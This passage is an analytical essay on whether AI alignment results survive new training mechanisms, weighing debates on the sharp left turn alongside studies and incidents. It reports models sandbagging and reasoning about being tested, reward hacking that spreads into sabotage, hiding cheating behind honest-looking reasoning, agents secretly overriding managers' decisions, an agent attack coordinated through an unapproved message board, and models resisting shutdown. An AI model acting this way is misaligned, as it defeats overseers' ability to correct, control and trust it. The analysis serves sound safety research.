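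Years before GPT-4, Bostrom published a prediction that AIs would behave well. Barnett objected that the prediction was about AIs that pretend. Bostrom's main example is an AI that behaves well in order to build up strength, but neither Barnett nor Kokotajlo thought GPT-4-era models were doing this. Those models seemed to understand what an off-switch was and still let people turn them off.

Kokotajlo pointed to a second example in the same passage, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by working well and being pleasant, so it is sincerely helpful. Once it is clever enough, it realizes that it could please the sponsor more reliably by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Kokotajlo thought it plausible, though not certain, that GPT-4's values were similarly close to what people want but not close enough. Barnett found this reasonable.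 He wanted people to change their minds significantly but was not asking them to declare the problem solved.

The electrode story is closer to the sharp left turn than the story about pretending is, because the AI's motives stay the same while its options grow. But because Bostrom's passage covers both sincere and insincere good behavior, it rules out less than an account of only one would. It therefore deserves credit for predicting that weak AIs would behave well, but little for explaining why.

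Another participant, who doubted Barnett's memory of past claims, recalled researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 plan to start with a weak, aligned AI and build stronger ones from it step by step. Most commenters granted him the weak, aligned AI and objected to the later steps. Yudkowsky did the same in 2018, questioning whether alignment would survive as capabilities increased. This is good evidence against the charge that proponents adopted their present answer only after language models turned out to be friendly.

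Kokotajlo had also changed his mind somewhat. He once thought developers might train an agent in games and simulations and only later deploy it in the real world, much like the company in Soares's story of OpenMind. Language models instead gained broad knowledge before they could act independently for long. This gave researchers time to study models' internals, use weaker AIs to check stronger ones and read the models' written reasoning. Kokotajlo said he had become more hopeful about the technical problem several times, and that language models accounted for less than half of that change. He still put the chance of disaster above 50%, because he expected powerful AI sooner and had become more pessimistic about people coordinating.

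### Where the two forecasts differ

Barnett then forecast that over the next few years models would become significantly more agentic, meaning better at pursuing goals on their own, while remaining about as willing to accept correction and shutdown. He thought this would hold for systems that used 10 to 1,000 times more computing power. Kokotajlo asked whether such a forecast could be tested before the apocalypse and suspected it could not. He feared that AIs would accept correction while they were worse than humans at acting independently, and would stop accepting it around the time they caught up.

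| Stage | Barnett | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are clearly worse than humans at independent work | They accept correction | They mostly accept correction |
| AIs are about as good as humans | They accept correction | They may well stop accepting it |
| AIs are clearly better | They still accept correction | It is probably too late to correct them |

The forecasts differ before the point of no return only if AIs spend some time near human level without being able to take over. Barnett expected a gradual rise with no sharp threshold, and he asked Kokotajlo how sharp the change would be. Kokotajlo had no ready answer. He agreed that a long wait would make a period of partly independent AIs more likely, and that he would then have to say what he expected during that period. They discussed bets but didn't settle on one.

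This exchange makes it hard to argue that the worry predicts nothing. Bostrom predicted that weak AIs would behave better as they improved, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect odd failures to keep appearing in unusual situations. The charge that the theory can be made to fit any result is also too strong, since Kokotajlo became more hopeful as results came in. That charge applies more to Yudkowsky if he treats every fix as hiding the problem.

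Critics are right that the worry is vague. Bostrom does not say how intelligent an AI must be before it turns against people, Kokotajlo could not say how sudden the change would be, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how rare odd failures would have to become before they gave up the theory of alien drives. Proponents could fix this by specifying a level of independence and a rate of failure. Until they do, critics can reasonably give them little credit when a new incident occurs.

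Both sides also expected much of the good behavior that critics cite, so it favors neither. It does count against people who thought even weak AIs would be hard to steer. But the two sides disagree about Barnett's forecast for more agentic models, and models have become much more agentic since he made it.

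## Have new mechanisms already broken alignment results?

Until about 2022, AI models gained ability mainly from more parameters and more training text. Companies have since added other mechanisms, chiefly reinforcement learning on long reasoning and long-running work with tools, in which a model edits files, runs programs and uses websites for hours or days. Earlier scaling sweeps did not include these mechanisms, so the unsampled-mechanism objection applies to them, and we can now check whether their results held.

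This test is indirect because it covers mechanisms that have already arrived, not the feared one. Past changes of mechanism serve as evidence about the next, much as the contents of Goodman's earlier bags of marbles are evidence about the next bag.

### What a fair trial looks like

Suppose a laboratory takes the largest model from the invented sweep, which failed to stop in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and makes two copies. It trains one copy with reinforcement learning on long reasoning and gives the other the same amount of ordinary training. If the first copy then fails to stop in 90 of the tasks and the second in 21, the new mechanism probably caused the increase. If both fail in 90, the extra training caused it, regardless of mechanism.

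People could still disagree about whether alignment had broken. If a week of safety training brought the 90 failures back down to 20, a critic would say that alignment had survived because the usual repairs worked, and a proponent would say that the old result had not carried over. Both would be right. A repaired failure supports the unsampled-mechanism objection, which is about whether old results are good evidence. The sharp left turn also requires that people cannot make the repair in time, and a repaired failure counts slightly against that.

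Comparing successive commercial models is a poor substitute for this experiment, because they usually differ in size, data and safety training as well as in mechanism. Developers can get better evidence by testing versions of one model saved during its training. Outside researchers can do so by training open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with and without the suspected cause.

### Long reasoning in o3

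OpenAI's o3 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of this training, before any safety training. They gave the same tests to earlier and later versions of the model, which is close to a fair test of what the training changed.

They counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although none of the training tasks in this stretch were about alignment. It stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

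Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit that they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody outside the scenario will grade or check its work. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the model reasoned more and more about being tested as training went on when they told it that scoring too well would block its release, but not when they told it that scoring too badly would.

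The model's actions changed less than what it wrote. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that will determine its powers in a later deployment, then has to give a copy to a safety board that refuses upgrades to power-seeking models. The test checks whether the model gives the board false answers. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended near its starting level, which was already high.

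OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training, and the results differed sharply between tests.

| Test | Misaligned actions before safety training | Misaligned actions in the released o3 | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

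The first row looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons. Both measures got worse in the second row, which they describe as rare.

The new mechanism did not make o3 act noticeably worse in the survey test. Successful cheating also remained very uncommon during this part of its training, and the model never took on a malicious personality. But the result weakens one of the auxiliary assumptions that sweeps depend on, that models behave in a test as they would outside it. If a model acts well when it expects to be checked, a good score may hold only when it has that expectation. The habit isn't unique to o3. Another OpenAI post describes in-training versions of several leading models reasoning explicitly about what their grader wants.

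Results for the later model GPT-5 were also mixed. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, but still sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

### When training rewards cheating

The clearest reported break involves reward hacking, which reinforcement learning encourages whenever a flawed task lets a model collect the reward without doing the work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat this way on coding tasks from the company's real training. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models also showed strong and consistent misbehavior on unrelated tests, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious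 users.

MacDiarmid and colleagues first made sure that the models knew about the available cheats, either by describing them in the instructions or by training the models on invented documents about them. The experiment therefore does not simply show what happens when a company leaves its training alone. The documents alone did not make the models worse on the alignment tests, so the damage came with the reinforcement learning that followed. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable there, so that it did not learn to see itself as disobedient.

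Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Anthropic's models, so they repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained models with the same reinforcement learning but with the cheats disabled. They measured misalignment as the average failure rate over six tests.

Cheating was easy to produce, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. Among models that had learned about the cheats from documents, average failure rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The model with the highest average failed 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 2.4% of the time on average across the other five tests. Its comparison model had also become somewhat worse, which made the effect of cheating less certain. In a different setup that the team created by mistake, three of the four models became more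 misaligned and the largest became less so.

When Golechha and colleagues penalized models for drifting too far from their original behavior, the models still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly. A developer who relied on that reasoning would have missed the cheating. These models were also less misaligned on the other tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no general misalignment resulting from reward hacking. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of coding tasks without telling them that cheats existed. Both models discovered cheats and also used them on unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" beforehand. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, though, the models scored about zero both before and after training, except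 on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

They then tried to provoke broader misalignment. Partway through training, they added an instruction never to cheat, so that a model could earn the reward only by disobeying. The cheating dropped for a while and then returned, but the models did not become misaligned in other ways.

| Study | How the models learned about the cheats | Did cheating spread into broader misalignment? |
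|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Documents or instructions | Yes, on all the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents or instructions | Sometimes, mostly on one or two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | By trial and error | No |

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that invented documents about cheating may teach a model to associate cheating with a bad character. The choice of models is probably not the whole explanation, because both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behavior. They also admit that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak.

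These results don't fully support either side. The mechanism did not automatically lead to misalignment, contrary to what a simple version of the worry might suggest. But the outcome depended on training details that nobody would have thought to record in a sweep over model size. If three teams get such different results from one mechanism, a result from one mechanism is weak evidence about another.

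### Long-running work with tools

A model with tools can do damage that a chatbot can't. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in simulated workplaces. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment, but its managers have decided to go ahead. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and recorded whether the model changed the experiment without permission.

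The models made the change in 100 of the 240 runs and told the team in 88 of them. Of the 12 runs with secret changes, 11 were by Gemini 3.1 Pro and one was by Kimi K2.6. The other ten models made no secret changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs, but its secret changes were nearly as common in the runs where it voiced no suspicion.

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI give a rough picture of change over successive versions.

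| Model, from older to newer within each company | Runs with an unauthorized change, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |

There is no steady trend, and there are too few runs to rank the models. A model that intervenes in 2 of 20 runs could have a true rate between about 3% and 30%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario largely by testing Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may trigger failures more readily in those models than in later ones. Because they searched for failures on purpose, the results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

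Still, they bear on whether companies repair problems or only hide them. Anthropic has reported large improvements on the blackmail scenarios that earlier versions of its models failed. Lynch and colleagues then tried different scenarios and found different failures. A proponent would expect roughly this if each repair covered only the cases developers had seen, but a critic would also expect researchers who look hard for failures to find some.

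At least one serious failure has occurred outside a simulated workplace. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which METR (2026) investigated on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research put the number of attacking agents at about 700, a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The agents communicated through a message board that nobody had approved. This makes the incident unusually relevant to Soares's argument, because he expects dangerous gains to come from outside training, and a store of shared messages is a crude case of that. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from the models' training, so it can't establish whether that training, the tools or the message board was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its approach to releasing models after the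 attack.

OpenAI's next models gave mixed results on alignment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Later that month, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was meant to be especially good at working without human help.

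This looks like a case in which more independence brought worse alignment. But the reports contain no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with those of GPT-6 Astra, and they don't explain how the two models' training differed. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a new mechanism was responsible. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company apparently judged that it could fix or avoid the problems.

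GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is even harder to classify. Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect bad ones. The behavior may come from more training of the same kind, even though it resembles a break caused by a new mechanism. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai applied the reinforcement learning recipe of the previous model, GLM-5.2, to a larger and more varied set of tasks. If that extra training produced the behavior, a longer sweep could have found it. To know, we would need to run the same test on GLM-5.2.

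### Does ability carry over further than alignment?

These cases all concern particular mechanisms, while Soares makes the general claim that abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They found that models that had learned to work with text in an unfamiliar form often kept most of their skill but became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. This is the pattern Soares predicts, on a small scale and in a setting where researchers could measure both ability and alignment.

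This doesn't show that the models' goals failed to generalize along with their abilities. Refusing harmful requests is a narrow kind of alignment that developers train mostly on ordinary text, so it may fail on strange text simply because the safety training didn't include any. Developers could presumably add some. Soares worries about situations that they can't anticipate, and the finding supports him to the extent that an AI will encounter many of those.

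It would help if people could predict how alignment training spreads. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their behavior on up to 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company's models should behave. They also tried to predict these side effects before training. Predictions from comparing written descriptions of the values were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 with the actual results, while predictions from comparing activity inside the model reached 0.45, where the best possible score for this type of prediction was about 0.89.

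So even under familiar training methods, researchers can predict only part of how one piece of alignment training affects the rest. But Liu and colleagues found that different models represent the relations between these values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. If that similarity also held when the mechanism changed, it would be the sort of connecting fact that Norton asks for. They did not test this, because they studied only language models with fairly conventional training.

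### Two forecasts

In December 2023 Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that language models are safe because they are limited, and forecast that they would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries". We can now check that forecast. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

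By any ordinary standard this is a stellar discovery. Ruthenis could point out that the full forecast was about systems that invent whole new fields or revolutionize technology on their own. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Alpöge's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof of an old conjecture is also not a new field. This defense preserves a much weaker claim than most readers would have taken from the forecast in 2023.

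Ruthenis could also say that the mechanism has changed. The forecast assumed "the current training setup", and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. This would excuse the forecast, but it creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because Ruthenis held that a single limit holds back both ability and danger. If the new training removed that limit, today's best models should be plotting in secret.

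There are a few signs of this, such as Gemini's secret changes to the experiment, but ten of the 12 models that Lynch and colleagues tested made no such changes. Someone who defends Ruthenis therefore has to accept that the forecast was wrong, that the two limits are separate, or that the real limit is still in place and proving the Riemann hypothesis did not require removing it. The last is possible, but it makes the limit much harder to identify than it seemed in 2023.

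The same event gives proponents some support. A large gain in ability came after companies added new sources of ability, and step 2 of the unsampled-mechanism objection leads one to expect the dangerous gain to come the same way. Critics can answer that the gain that did occur came without a turn.

In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Barnett forecast that models would become much more agentic while remaining about as willing to accept correction and shutdown. The first half has clearly come true. On the second half, he thought more specifically that if GPT-5 or GPT-6 did very well on a test of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, people would probably still find it easy to shut down, with no resistance by default.

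Some evidence supports Barnett's forecast. GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, and GPT-6 Astra took fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was also able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when it disliked the results, although an unreleased model has little opportunity to resist. Other evidence counts against the forecast. Models overrode their managers in 100 of the 240 runs by Lynch and colleagues, and OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra acting outside its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was built for independence and failed its safety tests, which fits Kokotajlo's fear of a breakdown near human level better than it fits Barnett's forecast.

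But none of this directly measures willingness to accept shutdown. A model might exceed its task because it is overeager and still stop when told to. Direct measurements have problems too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one well-known study found models sabotaging shutdown even after an instruction to allow it, but that a later investigation traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and to rewards for finishing the task. Scoring Barnett's forecast properly would require running the same unambiguous shutdown test on models from the GPT-4 period and on current ones. He also never said how large a change "roughly equally" would permit. For now I would call his forecast partly right and mostly unscored.

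### Counting the changes

Someone who wants a number from this record can use a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Suppose that each change of mechanism has the same unknown chance of breaking alignment, and that every value of that chance seemed equally likely before anyone looked. If *s* out of *n* changes led to a break, the probability that the next one will is:

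P(next change breaks alignment) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If each change has probability *p* of breaking a result, the probability of no breaks in four changes is (1 − *p*)⁴. Averaging *p* from 0 to 1, weighted by that probability, gives an estimated break rate of (1/30) / (1/5), or 1/6. The same calculation for one break in four changes gives 2/6, or 1/3.

The four changes could be, for example, long reasoning, training that rewards cheating, long-running work with tools, and learning to work in an unfamiliar form of text. A critic might count no breaks, because nobody has shown that any of the damage was beyond repair. Someone else might count only Anthropic's result, because it is the one large and consistent effect of training on a company's real tasks. A proponent might add the attack on Hugging Face and the finding by Li and colleagues, for a total of three.

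The table also gives the confidence of a person choosing between two views. On the first, each change has a 60% chance of breaking alignment, and on the second, a 10% chance. The person starts with 30% confidence in the first view.

| Breaks in four changes | Laplace's estimate for the next change | Confidence that breaks are common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 2% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 18% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% |
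| 3 | 2/3 | 98% |

There are so few changes that classifying three cases differently moves the last column from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other.

Even the most reassuring row is less reassuring over a longer period. After four changes without a break, the same assumptions give a probability of 5/(5 + *k*) that the next *k* changes will also pass without one, or one half when *k* is 5.

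### Why people will classify the cases differently

The number of changes is debatable. Long reasoning and training that rewards cheating both involve reinforcement learning, and counting them as one mechanism leaves three changes instead of four. With one break in three changes, Laplace's rule gives a 2/5 chance that the next change causes a break. The changes are also not independent, since they all happened to language models from a few companies.

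Measuring whether an alignment result has broken is no easier. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers several times, using different AI judges and different cutoffs for calling an answer misaligned, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Many of the average failure rates that Golechha and colleagues reported are about this size, so those rates are less informative than the comparison Golechha and colleagues made with models that could not cheat.

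A single rate of misbehavior can also hide a change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. If a new mechanism doubled a model's deception and halved its flattery, the overall rate might barely change. Whether alignment had broken would then depend on which behavior mattered more.

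Publication probably distorts the record too. Studies in which a new mechanism breaks something are more interesting than studies in which nothing happens, and Lynch and colleagues chose their case studies because they were failures. But companies can also see failures in models they never release, and outsiders mostly can't. GPT-6.1 Astra became known because OpenAI had planned to launch it.

### Why the next change may be different

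Soares can object to this kind of test because he expected many of the dangerous gains to come from outside gradient descent, and reinforcement learning on long reasoning still uses gradient descent. Developers therefore still have a way to correct the model's goals as its abilities grow. On his view, if alignment survives this kind of change, that is only mild evidence about a system that improves by accumulating its own knowledge. Long-running work with tools is closer to that kind of system, and it has also produced the most alarming incident. One incident can't establish a pattern, but proponents can reasonably give it more weight than the results from o3.

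The models in the record were also too weak to take over, so people could still investigate and respond to every failure. Since the record could not include an irreversible failure, the absence of one is weak evidence that such failures are rare. The evidence would be stronger if the recorded failures had been getting steadily easier to repair.

Critics can make a similar objection about the breaks, because researchers at Anthropic gave their models knowledge of the cheats, and Li and colleagues used text that hardly anyone writes. Future mechanisms may also come with better tests and safety training, partly because of these studies, so the past rate of breaks may overstate the danger.

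Both objections are legitimate, but each limits how the person who raises it can use the evidence. A proponent who says o3 is too unlike the feared system to be reassuring can't treat Anthropic's cheating models as a strong warning unless they resemble that system more closely than o3 does. A critic who dismisses the cheating models as artificial has to look just as hard at the conditions under which other models did well.

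## Could the feared mechanism be tested before it is built?

Nobody has built the mechanism that proponents fear, so past changes of mechanism can only stand in for it. Physicists have had a similar problem with experiments that might have been disastrous. For the Large Hadron Collider, they pointed to similar collisions that already happen in nature, and for the first atomic test, they calculated the worst that could happen. Both methods worked, but in 1954 physicists trusted a model of a hydrogen bomb that left out one reaction, and the explosion was more than twice as large as predicted.

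### Cosmic rays as a natural sample

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring near Geneva where the laboratory CERN smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. CERN asked five physicists to review the danger. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth since it formed.

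A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts that hits a proton at rest makes as much energy available as a collision at the LHC. About 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays with at least that energy strike each square centimeter of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^18 square centimeters and the planet is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so more than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit it. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expected about 10^17 collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC program about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

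This comparison is nearly exact for one of the feared disasters. Some physicists had speculated that a collision could create a bubble of a more stable kind of empty space, which would expand and destroy everything. Such a bubble would spread wherever it formed, so the survival of the universe is direct evidence that collisions of this energy do not create one.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weak evidence that neutral black holes from the LHC would be safe. Cosmic rays that hit the Earth produce particles that keep moving very fast, while new particles from the LHC tend to move slowly. The Earth would stop a fast black hole with an electric charge, but a fast neutral one might pass straight through. A slow neutral one from the LHC might stay in the Earth.

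Physicists closed the gap by looking for better samples. Neutron stars, the extremely dense remnants of some dead stars, would stop even a fast neutral black hole. But as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains, their strong magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays so much that the resulting collisions are weaker than those at the LHC. White dwarfs, also stellar remnants, are less dense, and some have strong magnetic fields too, so only certain ones are useful. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by Giddings and Mangano, found that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have destroyed these white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers see some that are billions of years old.

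Theory covered the remaining cases. The idea that the LHC might make black holes comes from theories with extra dimensions. Ellis and colleagues explain that in versions with seven or more dimensions of space and time, a trapped black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. The evidence from white dwarfs was needed only for versions with five or six dimensions.

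This argument succeeded because physicists knew which differences between a cosmic ray and the LHC mattered, and could find stars that made up for them. The result was also easy to interpret, since a star either still exists or does not. Looking at other stars also avoided a problem with arguing from our own survival, because we could notice if they were missing, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

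### Human evolution as a natural sample

Proponents treat human evolution as a naturally occurring sample of the mechanism. Natural selection favored ancestors with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, either through their own children or through relatives. In the analogy, selection is the training and fitness is the score. Selection produced brains that coped well with life on the savanna and also turned out to be good at physics.

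Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger, sexual desire and other drives that led to many descendants under the conditions of the time, but it did not give them a wish to spread their genes. When people later understood evolution, they did not begin eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They also invented contraception. Proponents see both halves of the sharp left turn here, because human abilities carried over to new conditions but the match between human motives and fitness did not.

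Critics dispute the second half. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes summarizes Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace's more optimistic argument that humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that most countries have too few births to replace their populations, and that people who explicitly wanted to spread their genes would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. He also thinks the dispute has no answer because evolution never intended anything, so nobody can say, for example, whether it would count as a failure if our descendants replaced DNA with another molecule.

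The human sample is harder to interpret than the white dwarf sample because people agree on what happened to humans, but not on whether it was a failure of alignment.

### Was the jump peculiar to evolution?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans made a sudden jump in ability but attributes it to a flaw in how evolution works. Almost everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, and only small changes in the species' genes carry over.

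Humans got around this flaw by passing on knowledge through culture. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation of 20 years, during which evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope thinks this fully explains the jump, without any small change to the brain that suddenly made intelligence general.

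AI developers do not waste learning in this way. With a fixed amount of computing power, they do best by training one large model, and badly by training millions of tiny ones and deleting them. Researchers have tried training with a fast learner inside a slower one. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learner as on the outer one, but later work performed about as well with almost no inner learning.

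Pope argues that to repeat evolution's conditions, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that supervises it, and let it run without limits. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accident record.

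Pope still thinks AI could progress rapidly by two other routes. AIs might contribute to AI research, which speeds up the next round of research, or gather their own data, for example by running biology experiments faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than culture was, and thinks researchers can study both in existing systems and alignment methods will mostly keep working.

Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, arguing that Pope's two routes look very much like culture. He compared AIs that improve the training of other AIs to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out data to parents who choose what their children learn. He also asked why the inner learner would need to be billions of times stronger, when being stronger than its supervisor might be enough.

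Mowshowitz's main argument is that if humans had instead improved gradually over millions of years and consciously tried to spread their genes, it would be crazy for people not to change their expectations about AI at all. What did happen must then be evidence about AI too.

Pope answered by comparing how likely the human jump would be with and without the general features of learning systems that Soares thinks cause sharp left turns. Soares thinks the jump would have been very unlikely without those features, which would make it strong evidence for them. Pope thinks culture would have caused the jump with or without them, so the jump is no evidence for them.

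The table illustrates this exchange with invented numbers for someone who starts out 30% confident that such general features exist. In every row, the human jump had a 99% chance of happening if these features exist.

| Chance of the human jump without general features | Confidence after the jump | Confidence if there had been no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (close to Soares's view) | 89% | Less than 1% |
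| 50% | 46% | 1% |
| 90% (close to Pope's view) | 32% | 4% |

Even in the last row, a history without a jump would have lowered confidence a great deal, so Mowshowitz is right about the imagined case. But the jump that did happen barely raises it. Pope's "no evidence" is a slight overstatement, because a jump would have to be just as likely without general features as with them, and nobody can be sure of that. Still, if culture would very probably have caused a jump by itself, humans are weak evidence for a general tendency. It is hard to find out whether culture would have done so, because only one species has gone through the change.

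Byrnes doubts that Pope has explained the jump. He thinks passing on ideas is part of it, but people also have to judge which ideas are good and build on them. In his second route, Pope suggests that people could follow an AI's progress by counting the new data it has gathered. Byrnes thinks this is nonsense, because some scientists have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement. In neuroscience, his own field, the useful data have often been published already, but nobody has analyzed them well.

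### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. In his story, which begins about 100,000 years ago, Ev wants to make humans who spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave as she wants, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

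When she returns, much of what she finds surprises her. People care intensely about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she designed. She made them curious so they would explore the land around them, but they stay indoors and explore video games.

| In the story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers |
| What a person learns in a lifetime | Training |
| An adult | A trained AI that goes on learning |
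| 100,000 years without Ev | A period in which AIs invent things without detailed human approval |

The new story no longer depends on how fast evolution works. Ev's surprises come from options that humans created for themselves, and Byrnes expects people who release such AIs to be surprised in the same way. He thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she returned after another 100,000 years, so he does not treat the human jump as a one-time event that culture explains.

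Barnett and colleagues raised a different objection to the evolution analogy in their November 2025 essay. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes every parameter of a network directly. Evolution is therefore like training one program that then trains another, so it is unsurprising that the second program has odd habits. The difficulty of predicting those habits is little evidence about a network whose training people control directly.

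They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will almost certainly grow up to agree. On this view, you do get what you train for.

Their objection also applies to Ev, who writes the drives but never chooses what people will learn, whereas developers choose both the reward and much of the data. Her story is therefore a better fit for an AI that learns mostly from its own experience after release than for a language model trained on human writing. If developers build the first kind of AI, Byrnes's analogy becomes more relevant and theirs less.

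The lending example also works less well over longer periods. Christian Europe condemned lending at interest for centuries but later largely accepted it, as trade and ideas about money changed. A generation's upbringing predicted its own beliefs well but not those of its distant descendants. An AI that accumulates its own knowledge might go through a comparable change much faster.

Ev's absence is the other weak point, since programmers could watch their AIs more closely than she watched humans. Byrnes considers this objection important, but he has less faith in tests before release. He writes that although he has seen a great deal of human behavior and can examine his own mind, he is still radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like.

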